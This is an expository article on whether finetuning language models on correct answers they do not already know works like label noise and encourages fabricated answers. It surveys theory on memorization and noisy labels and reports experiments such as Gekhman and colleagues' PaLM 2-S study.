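# Unknown facts as label noise in language model finetuning

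## The problem of training a model on answers it does not know

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, developers usually turn it into an assistant through supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains it further to reproduce given responses to given prompts. People or other models write these responses, usually without information about which facts the model being trained has already learned. Finetuning data therefore often contain correct answers that rely on facts the model has not learned. Since about 2021, researchers have suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to make up facts. This resembles a much older concern in machine learning about the effect of wrong labels, or label noise, on a classifier.

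*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of facts that PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, did and did not know before finetuning. Asked "Who founded Science of Mind?", the model reliably gave the correct answer, Ernest Holmes. Asked "Where is Benedict located?", it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas, but never Hubbard County, the answer in the dataset. A finetuning set can contain both question-answer pairs, and SFT treats them the same way.

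### What finetuning does with the two answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, then adjusts its parameters (the numerical weights that store what it has learned) to make the token that actually came next more probable. This makes it good at continuing text but not at conversation. Goldberg points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) that a pretrained model given a question may answer it, or may just as naturally produce more questions. Supervised finetuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but trains the model on prompts followed by the desired responses. The target is the response, or the token in it that the model is being trained to predict.

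The standard training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

and training changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers it. Suppose the model gives the first token of "Ernest Holmes" a probability of 0.9. The loss on that token is about 0.1. If the first token of "Hubbard County" has a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. The force with which training raises a target token's score, the number from which the model computes its probability, equals one minus that probability. It is 0.1 for the familiar answer and 0.999 for the unfamiliar one, so the fact that the model lacks pulls about ten times as hard.

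The formula is the same whether a target is improbable because the fact is new to the model, the wording is unusual, or the answer is false. If the dataset had wrongly placed Benedict in Louisiana, the loss on the first token would probably have been smaller than it was for the correct answer, because Louisiana was one of the model's top guesses.

The problem arises mainly in closed-book question answering, where the model must answer from its parameters alone. If the prompt includes a gazetteer entry for Benedict, the model can find the county there. Goldberg accordingly applies his argument only to requests for knowledge, and not to requests for creative writing or requests that the model can meet from a supplied text. An unknown target, then, is a correct target that the model can neither recall nor infer from the prompt, and so can only memorize. Memorizing here means fitting a training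 example in a way that does not help with any other, as when learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County does not help the model locate another small town.

Whether a training answer is unknown always depends on the model. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates model-specific unknown knowledge, which people have but a given model lacks, from model-agnostic unknown knowledge, which nobody has. Formally, a fact is model-specific unknown knowledge if the model gives the right answer a probability below some threshold under every possible wording of the question. Unknown knowledge is model-agnostic if no valid question-answer pair exists for it, as is presumably true of what Shakespeare had for breakfast on a particular Tuesday. A dataset cannot contain a correct answer to such a question, except an admission of ignorance, so every unknown target is model-specific.

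### Two harms under one name

Writers use "hallucination" for two failures. One is fabrication, where the model invents an answer it does not know. The other is factual forgetting, where finetuning causes the model to answer incorrectly a question it used to answer correctly. The term "factual forgetting" comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes these errors from those caused by gaps in pretraining. A model could show either failure without the other. It might keep every fact it had and still invent birthplaces for obscure people, or it might get capitals wrong that it used to know while correctly declining to give birthplaces it does not know.

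Finetuning experiments differ in which kind of hallucination they measure. Gekhman and colleagues count a finetuned model's wrong answer as a hallucination if the base model knew the right one, which is factual forgetting. They measure it indirectly, through accuracy on test questions that share no subject or answer with the training questions. Training on such questions cannot teach the model test facts that the base model lacked, so if one finetuned model scores below another, it must be missing more of the facts that the base model knew. They also note that a model may lose an answer because the fact is gone from its parameters or because it fails to use a fact that is still there.

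Accuracy of this kind barely measures fabrication. A model that answers "I don't know" to the question about Benedict scores zero, and so does a model that answers "Louisiana". To detect fabrication, an experimenter has to look at what the model does on questions it cannot answer, especially how often it abstains (says "I don't know" or otherwise declines to answer). This distinction matters because the people who first proposed the idea were worried about fabrication, while the best-known experiment on it measured forgetting.

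### Where the conjecture came from

A 2021 post by Leo Gao is the oldest of the works that Gekhman and colleagues credit with the conjecture. It discusses behavior cloning, which means training a system to copy what a demonstrator does. Gao's concern was broader than factual questions. When the demonstrator knows more than the model, the model can copy it faithfully only by guessing the missing information and then acting as confidently as the demonstrator did. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to act as if it knew less.

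OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who led the development of ChatGPT, described this problem in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, he pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and finetuning as learning a small function that operates on that graph. If the finetuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and the graph already contains that fact, the model gains no information but learns to look up what it knows and report it. If the data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, *Solo*, is missing from the graph, the model learns to answer questions even when it does not know the answers.

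Schulman therefore expected that small models finetuned on ChatGPT's output, a common practice at the time, would learn to hallucinate as well as to follow instructions, since ChatGPT's answers would draw on facts that the small models lacked. Later measurements suggest that such mismatches are common. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English. For pairs of models from different families, the Jaccard overlap in known facts (the number both models knew divided by the number at least one knew) was only 0.16 to 0.61. Much of what one model can correctly report will thus be new to another, at least among obscure facts like these.

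Goldberg, a computer scientist, wrote his essay the same month, largely to restate Schulman's argument at greater length. He starts from the fact that the people who write training answers cannot see what the model knows. If the model knows the answer, SFT strengthens the link between the question and that knowledge, as intended. If it does not, training pushes it to produce the answer anyway, and the model may either memorize the pair or generalize from it. Goldberg considers memorization harmless but of little use, since the purpose of finetuning is to improve answers to questions outside the training set. Trainers normally want generalization, but in this case it teaches the model to "make stuff up". Goldberg took this as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from scores.

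The essay makes an argument but reports no experiment, and readers objected in the comments. One asked how a model could learn to lie when every answer in the data is true. The objection is fair for the question and answer used in training, since after enough training the model will answer the Han Solo question correctly. But the conjecture is about the next obscure question, when the model has had practice answering such questions but doesn't know the answer to this one.

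Another reader thought the argument held only if finetuning changed just the last few layers and left the stored facts alone. If training updates every parameter, this reader argued, SFT is just more pretraining, and nobody thinks pretraining teaches a model to lie. This objection is serious, and it can be tested because Gekhman and colleagues updated all the parameters in their experiments.

A third objection was based on OpenAI's published results for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, in which the SFT version hallucinated less than the base model and less than versions further trained with reinforcement learning. Another commenter replied that the chart pooled models of several sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest. A better reply is that the chart counted made-up information in tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where the facts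 are in the prompt, so it is only loosely relevant to how a model answers from memory.

Goldberg's essay raises the central question of whether a model trained on answers it does not know memorizes them or generalizes from them, but gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. An experiment to settle this first needs a way to tell which answers the model knows.

### Measuring what a model knows

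Gekhman and colleagues built such a method, called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They ask the base model the same question many times and count the right answers. A base model will not reliably answer a bare question, so each prompt begins with four solved examples of the same type. For instance, a prompt asking what kind of work Ron Konopka does first gives the occupations of four other people. The choice of examples affects the answer, so they use ten different random sets of four.

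For each of the ten prompts, the model produces one greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers. The samples use a temperature of 0.5, which adds some randomness but still favors probable tokens. Each question therefore gets 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers, and its category depends on which of them are correct.

| Category | Rule | Question | Correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
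|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, at least one sample right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Actor, musician, film director, journalist |
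| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions built from entries in the Wikidata database. Of the 81,700 training questions that Gekhman and colleagues labeled, about a third were Unknown to PaLM 2-S. The share varied widely by subject. It was 52 percent for questions about which music label represents an artist and under 5 percent for questions about which country a place is in.

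Some of these labels are wrong because an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly. A model that placed Benedict in Minnesota, the state that contains Hubbard County, would have got no credit. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed the match and found 90 wrong, 6 paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 more or less specific than the reference. A model can also miss an answer by chance. If it gives the right answer once in a hundred samples on average, and the samples are independent, it will miss in all 160 about one time in five. Test results still support the Unknown label. After finetuning on other questions, no model in their comparison answered more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly, while properly stopped runs answered at least 95 percent of the HighlyKnown ones.

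Later studies change the categories in ways that affect comparisons between their results. Kaplan and colleagues keep only the two extremes, HighlyKnown and Unknown. Aijaz and colleagues draw eight samples and call a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter are right. A fact the model gets right once in eight tries therefore still counts as unknown, whereas SliCK would have required 170 failures. By that looser standard, their five models did not know 67 to 93 percent of the facts, depending on the model and the language.

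A deeper difficulty is that a model may hold a fact it never produces. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. SliCK would almost certainly classify such a fact as Unknown.

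Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reached a similar result using only the models' outputs. They gave 13 models a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before a fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could supply it in that familiar context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, frontier models at the time, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts tested. But without extra reasoning before the answer, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts. The recall test was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject.

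Aijaz and colleagues, by contrast, argue that most of the unknown facts in their data are missing from the models. Between 91 and 98 percent of the facts they labeled unknown never appeared in any of the eight samples, and a classifier reading the models' internal states could separate known from unknown questions well. Neither finding quite settles whether the facts are missing. A hidden fact of the kind found in *Inside-Out* also fails to appear in eight samples, and an internal signal that the model cannot answer is compatible with a stored fact that the model can't retrieve. The choice of facts probably explains much of the disagreement, because facts from obscure Arabic Wikipedia entries are far more likely to be missing from an open model than the facts in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark are to be missing from GPT-5.

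The difference between stored and absent facts could matter for finetuning, because training may only need to teach the model to produce a stored fact, but it has to add an absent one to the parameters. If the Unknown category includes both kinds, experiments that use it measure an average effect, and the effect of truly absent facts may be larger than that average.

### What counts as label noise

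Research on label noise developed around classification, where a network sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Each training example has a true label and a given label, and the given label is noisy if the two differ. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that between 8.0 and 38.5 percent of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupt. It also cites the finding that deep networks can fit a training set completely, whatever the share of corrupt labels, and then do poorly on new examples.

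The usual way to describe the noise is by the probability T(i, j) that an example of true class i carries the label j. Three forms recur in the literature:

- Uniform (or symmetric) noise strikes every class alike. With c classes and a noise rate τ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and turns into each of the other classes with probability τ/(c − 1). With ten classes and a rate of 40 percent, each wrong class receives about 4.4 percent.
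- Class-dependent (or asymmetric) noise follows a pattern among the classes. Song and colleagues' example is a dog, which an annotator is more likely to label a cat than a fish.
- Example-dependent (or instance-dependent) noise varies with the input itself, so that the probability becomes T(i, j, x). A blurred photograph of a dog is more likely to get the wrong label than a sharp one.

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) uses the same three forms and treats the second and third as more realistic than the first.

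Under all of these definitions, a correct answer that the model does not know is a clean label. Benedict is in Hubbard County, so the given label equals the true one, and a finetuning set of only such facts has a noise rate of zero. Neither Gao nor Goldberg mentions label noise, and the formal definitions as they stand do not allow the comparison, because T depends on the example and its class, not on the model being trained. Whether an answer is unknown does depend on the model. When Aijaz and colleagues moved from the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 to the 31-billion-parameter version, the share of facts that the model knew in Arabic rose from 6.5 to 12.9 percent, although the answers stayed the same. If correct answers can act as noise, they must be noise relative to a particular model.

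## When a correct answer acts as noise: the theory and its predictions

Suppose a finetuning set contains thousands of questions about where people were born, each with the correct town, and the people are so obscure that the model has learned nothing about them. The model can still make an informed guess, because a surname may suggest a region and more people are born in large towns than in small ones. Let K be all the information about a question that the model can use to predict the answer, and let Y be the target answer. K excludes any link between a name and an answer that the model memorizes during finetuning.

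*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a dataset much like this one, with invented people who each have six attributes, including a birthplace. A model cannot derive any attribute from the others.

### The best guess without the fact

Among questions that look alike to the model, each answer is right some share of the time. Write p(Y | K) for those shares and q(Y | K) for the probabilities that the model gives. The loss on one question is

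−log q(Y | K) = −log p(Y | K) + log [p(Y | K) / q(Y | K)]

and averaging over questions gives

average loss = H(Y | K) + D(p ‖ q).

The conditional entropy, H(Y | K), measures how uncertain the answer remains given everything in K. It does not depend on the model's probabilities, so training cannot lower it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q), measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the true shares p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. A model that does not memorize therefore reaches its lowest loss by giving each answer the probability p(Y | K), which is how common that answer is given K.

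In a hypothetical example, four towns, A, B, C and D, account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the people whose names look alike to the model. The table compares the loss for three ways of answering, measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Probabilities given to A, B, C and D | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 0.25 each | 1.39 | 0.11 |
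| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.78 | 1.50 |

The lowest possible loss is 1.28 nats. A model that samples its answers from the best probabilities is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30 percent of the time, and a model that always answers A is right 40 percent of the time. Training on more people does not change either accuracy. Putting nearly all the probability on A raises the average loss, because the loss is then large for the 60 percent of people born elsewhere.

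This calculation doesn't depend on the answers being true. If someone shuffles the towns among the people, each town appears as often as before, but most of the answers become false. The shares p(Y | K) stay the same, and so do the minimum loss and the best prediction. For a model with no prior information about these people, the correct and shuffled lists are statistically the same training set, which is the main reason for comparing unknown facts to label noise.

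The individual training steps lead to the same conclusion. Each example raises the target's score by one minus its probability and lowers every other answer's score by that answer's probability. Suppose there are ten people in the proportions above, and the model already makes the best guess, which gives A a probability of 0.4. The four people born in A each raise A's score by 0.6, or 2.4 in total, while the other six each lower it by 0.4, which is also 2.4. The changes cancel for the other three towns as well. The rest of each update is specific to one person, and a network can use it only to memorize that person's answer.

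### Acting on the guess

Gao's 2021 post reaches the same result by starting from the demonstrator whose behavior the model copies. Let x be the demonstrator's response and h the information that the demonstrator had and the model lacks. The model can only learn the overall probability of each response,

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h),

which adds up the responses the demonstrator would give under each possible h, weighted by how likely that h is. Sampling from P(x) is equivalent to drawing an h at random from the prior and then responding as if h were known to be true. In the birthplace example, h is the town. The model in effect picks a town and then writes what a well-informed person would write about someone born there, with the same confidence and perhaps a few matching details.

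The identity also explains why such a model does not answer "I don't know". Annotators who know the answer never write this, so P("I don't know" | h) is zero for every town, and the sum is zero too. If annotators decline to answer 5 percent of the questions, the model learns to decline about as often, but on the kinds of questions the annotators found hard, which may differ from the ones the model can't answer.

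Gao extended the argument to cases where the model has all the information but cannot work out the answer. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator. A model that copies this person but is worse at arithmetic will also rarely use one, and will get sums wrong. K therefore has to mean what the model can use, not what the prompt contains. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalizes a related idea for an observer with limited computation. It divides the information in data into structure that the observer can extract, called epiplexity, and a remainder that the observer cannot predict, called time-bounded entropy. More computation can move a long multiplication out of the unpredictable part, but not an obscure person's birthplace, because the name alone does not determine it.

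### Facts that appear once

Similar reasoning sets a minimum on how often a pretrained model makes things up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider "arbitrary" facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, whose truth no rule can determine. They contrast these with systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523. They call a model calibrated if the facts it gives a certain probability make up about that share of natural text.

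Their proof uses an estimate that dates from 1953 and bears the names of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If one draws n facts at random and some of them turn up exactly once, the share of such single appearances is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact drawn will be new. Call this share MF. A calibrated model has to give unseen facts roughly the probability that they have in reality. But it cannot tell true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99 percent probability over the choice of training data,

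hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

Suppose a model trains on a million posts about lunches, and half of the lunches appear only once. If the model is perfectly calibrated and false lunches far outnumber true ones, at least 49.3 percent of the lunches it describes will be invented.

The proof assumes error-free training data, at most one fact per document and no prompt. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable, since further training can reduce hallucination while worsening calibration. The argument also doesn't cover facts that appear several times, such as the titles of published articles, so invented references need another explanation.

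Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They showed that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate when its probabilities are used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They argue that hallucinations survive further training mainly because tests reward guessing.

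Both results concern pretraining, but they also imply a problem for finetuning. If a finetuning set contains one question about each of thousands of obscure people, every fact in it appears only once. A model calibrated to that set would invent an answer to almost every new question of that kind, provided there are many possible wrong answers.

### Deterministic noise

Unlike the standard definitions of label noise, a concept from statistical learning theory allows a correct answer to count as noise. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Overfitting*, a lecture from a course at Caltech, defines deterministic noise as the part of the target that a given learner cannot capture:

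f(x) − h*(x).

Here f is the true function, H is the set of functions the learner can choose from, and h* is the function in H that best approximates f.

The lecture illustrates this by fitting curves to 15 points that lie exactly on a polynomial of order 50, with no measurement error. One learner fits a polynomial of order 2 and the other a polynomial of order 10. On the 15 points, the more flexible learner has an error of about 0.00001, compared with 0.029 for the simpler one. Away from those points, its error is 7,680, compared with 0.120, so a flexible learner can overfit badly even when every data point is correct. In a companion example with a simpler curve and random errors in the data, the flexible learner again did much worse on new points, with an error of 9.00 compared with 0.127.

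The accompanying textbook, Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Learning From Data*, explains that the learning algorithm "cannot distinguish noise from signal" and spends part of its flexibility on fitting what it cannot model. The expected error on new points is the sum of three terms:

expected error = σ² + bias + variance.

Random noise adds σ² directly to the expected error, and deterministic noise appears in the bias. Both also increase the variance, which measures how much the fitted curve changes from one training set to another.

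Abu-Mostafa gives two differences between these kinds of noise. Deterministic noise depends on the learner, and it is fixed for a given input, so collecting the same data again would reproduce it. Unknown targets have both properties. Which targets are unknown depends on the model, and every annotator who looks up Benedict will write Hubbard County.

Applying deterministic noise to facts is an inference, since Abu-Mostafa's examples are curves and measure error as squared distance. A large network can also store any answer in a finetuning set, so if H contains everything the network could represent, the deterministic noise in those answers is zero. The analogy works only if H is limited to what the network can do without memorizing individual answers. Still, the flexible polynomial also fits its 15 training points almost perfectly and fails between them, much as a model that has memorized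 a thousand birthplaces fails on a person who wasn't in its training data.

### Where the comparison strains

A good learner can still be right every time when label noise is random. With ten classes and 40 percent uniform noise, "dog" is by far the most common label on photos of dogs, so a classifier that picks the most probable label will always answer "dog". In the birthplace example, however, the most probable town is right only 40 percent of the time, and more data of the same kind won't improve this.

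The usual remedies for label noise therefore need changing. Label correction, for example, replaces a suspicious label with the model's own prediction. This often restores the truth for a mislabeled dog, but for an unknown birthplace it would replace a true answer with a guess that is usually wrong. The developer wants the model to abstain here, but abstention is not one of the four towns, and training with cross-entropy will not teach the model to abstain unless the training data include abstentions.

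Unknown facts also stop being noise once the model learns them. After it has stored a person's birthplace, it can use that fact to answer, so H(Y | K) for that question falls to zero, whereas a wrong label stays wrong however well the network fits it. In addition, a dog labeled "cat" conflicts with thousands of correctly labeled dogs, but nothing else in the data contradicts a correct birthplace.

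Finally, memorizing a true answer is useful if the question comes up again. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the main obstacle to accuracy on rare cases is too little data, and not noisy labels. He defines how far a learner has memorized example i as

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training with i] − Pr[correct on i after training without i].

By this measure, the birthplace of someone from town D scores about 0.9 once the model has fitted it, since without that example the model would have answered D only a tenth of the time. A fact the model knew before finetuning scores close to zero.

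Feldman describes data as a mixture of many types, such as different species of bird in different poses. When a type has only one example in the training set, the learner cannot tell whether the example is from an uncommon type that will appear again or is an oddity that will not. A learner that ignored all such examples would do badly on the uncommon types, so the best strategy is to memorize them all. In one of Feldman's calculations, there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones of their type, and a learner that does not fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner.

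Feldman extends this to wrong labels. Memorizing a wrong label is harmful when many similar examples show the right one. But when an example is the only one of its type, and its label is more likely to be right than any other, the learner should memorize it. A correct answer about an obscure person meets both conditions, so on his account a model should memorize it.

How much this matters for finetuning depends on what else the memorized answer helps with. In Feldman's model, fitting one photo of a rare bird improves predictions for other photos of that bird. A birthplace helps only with questions about the same person. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can also combine rare examples they have memorized, and a memorized birthplace could help answer which country someone comes from. Gekhman and colleagues, however, tested their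 models on questions about other subjects, a design that can detect the harm from memorizing but not its main benefit.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far the theoretical arguments for memorization extend to typical datasets, and that memorizing errors may hurt when the noise rate is high.

### How networks fit wrong labels

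Much of what researchers know about how noise affects neural networks comes from image classification experiments published between 2016 and 2020. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with a random one. A standard network still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training photos, but only 9.78 percent on new ones, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 85.75 percent on new photos. On ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels.

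They also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks always fitted every label, but as the share of random labels grew, fitting took longer and the error on new photos rose steadily. It is still unclear why networks that can fit anything learn so well from correct labels, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is a recent attempt to explain it.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, corrupted 20 to 80 percent of the training data and found that the networks' accuracy on new, correctly labeled examples peaked before they had fitted the random labels, then fell as they fitted them. The networks apparently first learned patterns shared by many examples. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little effect on learning from real ones.

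One of their results suggests that noise does not always do much damage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, larger networks handled noisy data better, perhaps because they had room to store the noisy examples without disturbing the rest. This pattern did not appear for random labels on CIFAR-10.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation for why networks learn from correct labels before memorizing wrong ones. With 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, their network at first predicted the true class even for many of the mislabeled photos, then later switched to the wrong labels. They proved that the same happens in a simple linear model that separates two clusters of points. Each example changes the model in proportion to the gap between its label and the current prediction. These gaps are about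 equal at the start, so the correctly labeled majority has the most influence. As the model learns, the gaps shrink for correct examples and grow for wrong ones, until the wrong labels have more influence and the model memorizes them.

When a language model is finetuned, unknown answers produce larger gradients than familiar ones from the first step, so in that respect finetuning begins near the stage at which Liu and colleagues' classifier starts to memorize. All the examples share a format and a task, whereas the gradients from unknown answers point in different directions, so an early phase of useful learning is still plausible, though it may be short.

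Wrong labels and rare correct ones can affect a network in much the same way. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) groups atypical and noisy examples together as ones that networks tend to memorize because little else in the data resembles them.

### Noise that reappears in the answers

These experiments mostly counted errors without examining what the wrong answers were. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) examined them in *Distributional Generalization*. They divided the CIFAR-10 photos into animals and objects, then labeled 30 percent of the cats as objects, which made only 3 percent of all labels wrong. After fitting the training set completely, the network called about 30 percent of new cats objects and made few extra errors on other animals, although no label identified which animals were cats.

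Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that a network trained to zero error reproduces the distribution of training labels within every group it could learn to recognize. It behaves as if it were sampling from p(y | x), even when it outputs a single definite answer. Cross-entropy alone does not explain this, because it only encourages the right probabilities, and the effect also appears in methods that do not use it. The network has to be able to recognize the group and has to fit the noise. When they stopped training early, the network did not reproduce the 30 percent.

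One of their examples, which has no wrong labels added, is close to the problem of unknown facts. AlexNet, an early image network, classified only 56.5 percent of ImageNet photos correctly but recognized nearly all dogs as dogs. Terriers make up 22.4 percent of the dogs, and the network labeled 20.9 percent of the dogs as terriers. It kept the proportion about right even though it mislabeled some individual dogs.

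In the birthplace example, the conjecture implies that memorization changes how a model guesses, even if the model always outputs its most probable answer. Before memorizing, the model would answer A for all 100 new people and be right about 40 times. After memorizing, it would spread its answers over the four towns in the training proportions and be right about 30 times.

The cat experiment also complicates the noise comparison. The errors were confined to cats because the network could distinguish cats from other animals. Aijaz and colleagues found that a classifier can separate known from unknown questions fairly well using a language model's internal states. If finetuning uses the same difference, the model should fabricate answers to unknown questions and keep answering known ones correctly. Any loss of known facts would then need another explanation.

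### Wrong labels in language model finetuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures how errors in training data affect three language models finetuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The errors were either wrong targets or small flaws in the input, such as typos, and appeared in 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training examples. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, for question answering, both on clean test data.

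| Model | Task | No added errors | 40% wrong targets | 40% with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Sentiment | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| GPT-2 | Question answering | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | Sentiment | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2 | Question answering | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Sentiment | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Llama-2 | Question answering | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 |

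Wrong targets did far more damage than typos. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, Qwen2 did little better than chance on two-class sentiment classification. Some of the scores are erratic, so small differences in the table mean little. Llama-2, for example, scored 52.2 on question answering with 30 percent wrong targets but 73.9 with 40 percent.

The study confirms that supervised finetuning is vulnerable to ordinary label noise, but it does not test unknown facts. Its question-answering task supplies a passage that contains the answer, and the wrong targets are answers to other questions. A model can use the passage to detect that such a target does not fit, but it has no way to check an unknown birthplace. The study also cites work by Tänzer and colleagues, who finetuned the language model BERT on noisy data and observed a fitting phase, a settling phase and then memorization. This suggests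 that the order seen in image networks also occurs in pretrained language models.

### Six predictions

If unknown targets affect a language model the way wrong labels affect a classifier, the following predictions should hold in finetuning experiments. They are inferences from the theory and from experiments on other tasks, and some would also follow from other explanations.

1. **The model fits unknown targets late.** Each unknown target pulls harder than a known one, but these pulls largely cancel, so the model should learn the format and the familiar answers first. This is weak evidence for the comparison, because almost any theory predicts that a model takes longer to learn what it does not already know.

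2. **Stopping early avoids most of the harm.** A model that has seen the unknown targets but not yet fitted them should keep nearly all of its earlier accuracy. Accuracy on separate test questions should peak and then decline, as it did in Arpit and colleagues' image networks.

3. **The harm follows the number of unknown targets memorized.** Their mere presence in the data should matter little. Two models trained on the same data for different lengths of time should therefore differ, and the one that has fitted more of the unknown answers should do worse.

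4. **Answers to new unknown questions follow the distribution of the unknown targets.** A model trained on the four towns should give those towns, in roughly those proportions, to people it has never encountered. If the targets for unfamiliar people are "I don't know", it should say that. This is the most distinctive prediction about fabrication, since a theory in which finetuning merely damages stored facts gives no reason to expect it.

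5. **Removing or relabelling unknown targets helps, and the cleanest data work best.** Relabelling here means replacing the answer with an abstention. In its strict form, the prediction is that a model does best when it trains only on facts that it already knows reliably. Feldman's theory points the other way for questions that will come up again, because removing a rare true answer takes away the model's only chance to learn it.

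6. **Noise-robust losses help.** These losses limit the influence of targets to which the model gives a low probability, so they should weaken the pull of unknown facts. They cannot tell an unknown fact from a familiar one in unusual wording, however, so some of the benefit may come at the price of slower learning of the new format.

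## Controlled experiments: how unknown facts affect known ones

Gekhman and colleagues ran the best-known test of the first three predictions on PaLM 2-S. They finetuned it on question-answer pairs from EntityQuestions and varied the share of Unknown facts, as classified by SliCK, while holding almost everything else fixed. Every training set had 6,142 pairs covering 12 relations, such as where someone was born or which music label represents an artist, in the same proportions. Otherwise, a set with more Unknown facts would also have had more questions about music labels.

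Gekhman and colleagues trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, by which time it answered every training question correctly. Its accuracy on a separate development set was highest after 5 to 10 epochs, and stopping training at that point is called early stopping.

About a third of the 10,481 test questions were Unknown to the base model. A model that recalled every fact it knew to any degree would therefore score about 67 percent, and scores in the low 40s are good by this standard.

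### Harm that arrives late

The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the Known ones (the other three SliCK categories combined). At early stopping, it had fitted most of the Known pairs but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones in every mixture. This agrees with the first prediction.

At every training length, test accuracy was lower when a larger share of the training facts were Unknown. But because the training sets were all the same size, those with more Unknown facts also had fewer Known ones, and the lower accuracy might have come from having fewer useful examples. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown facts from each set and trained new models on what remained.

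Removing the Unknown facts from the training data changed accuracy very little at early stopping. After 50 epochs, models trained with the Unknown facts did worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of Unknown facts in the data. Between early stopping and the last epoch, models trained only on Known facts lost very little accuracy, while accuracy with an even mixture of Known and Unknown facts fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

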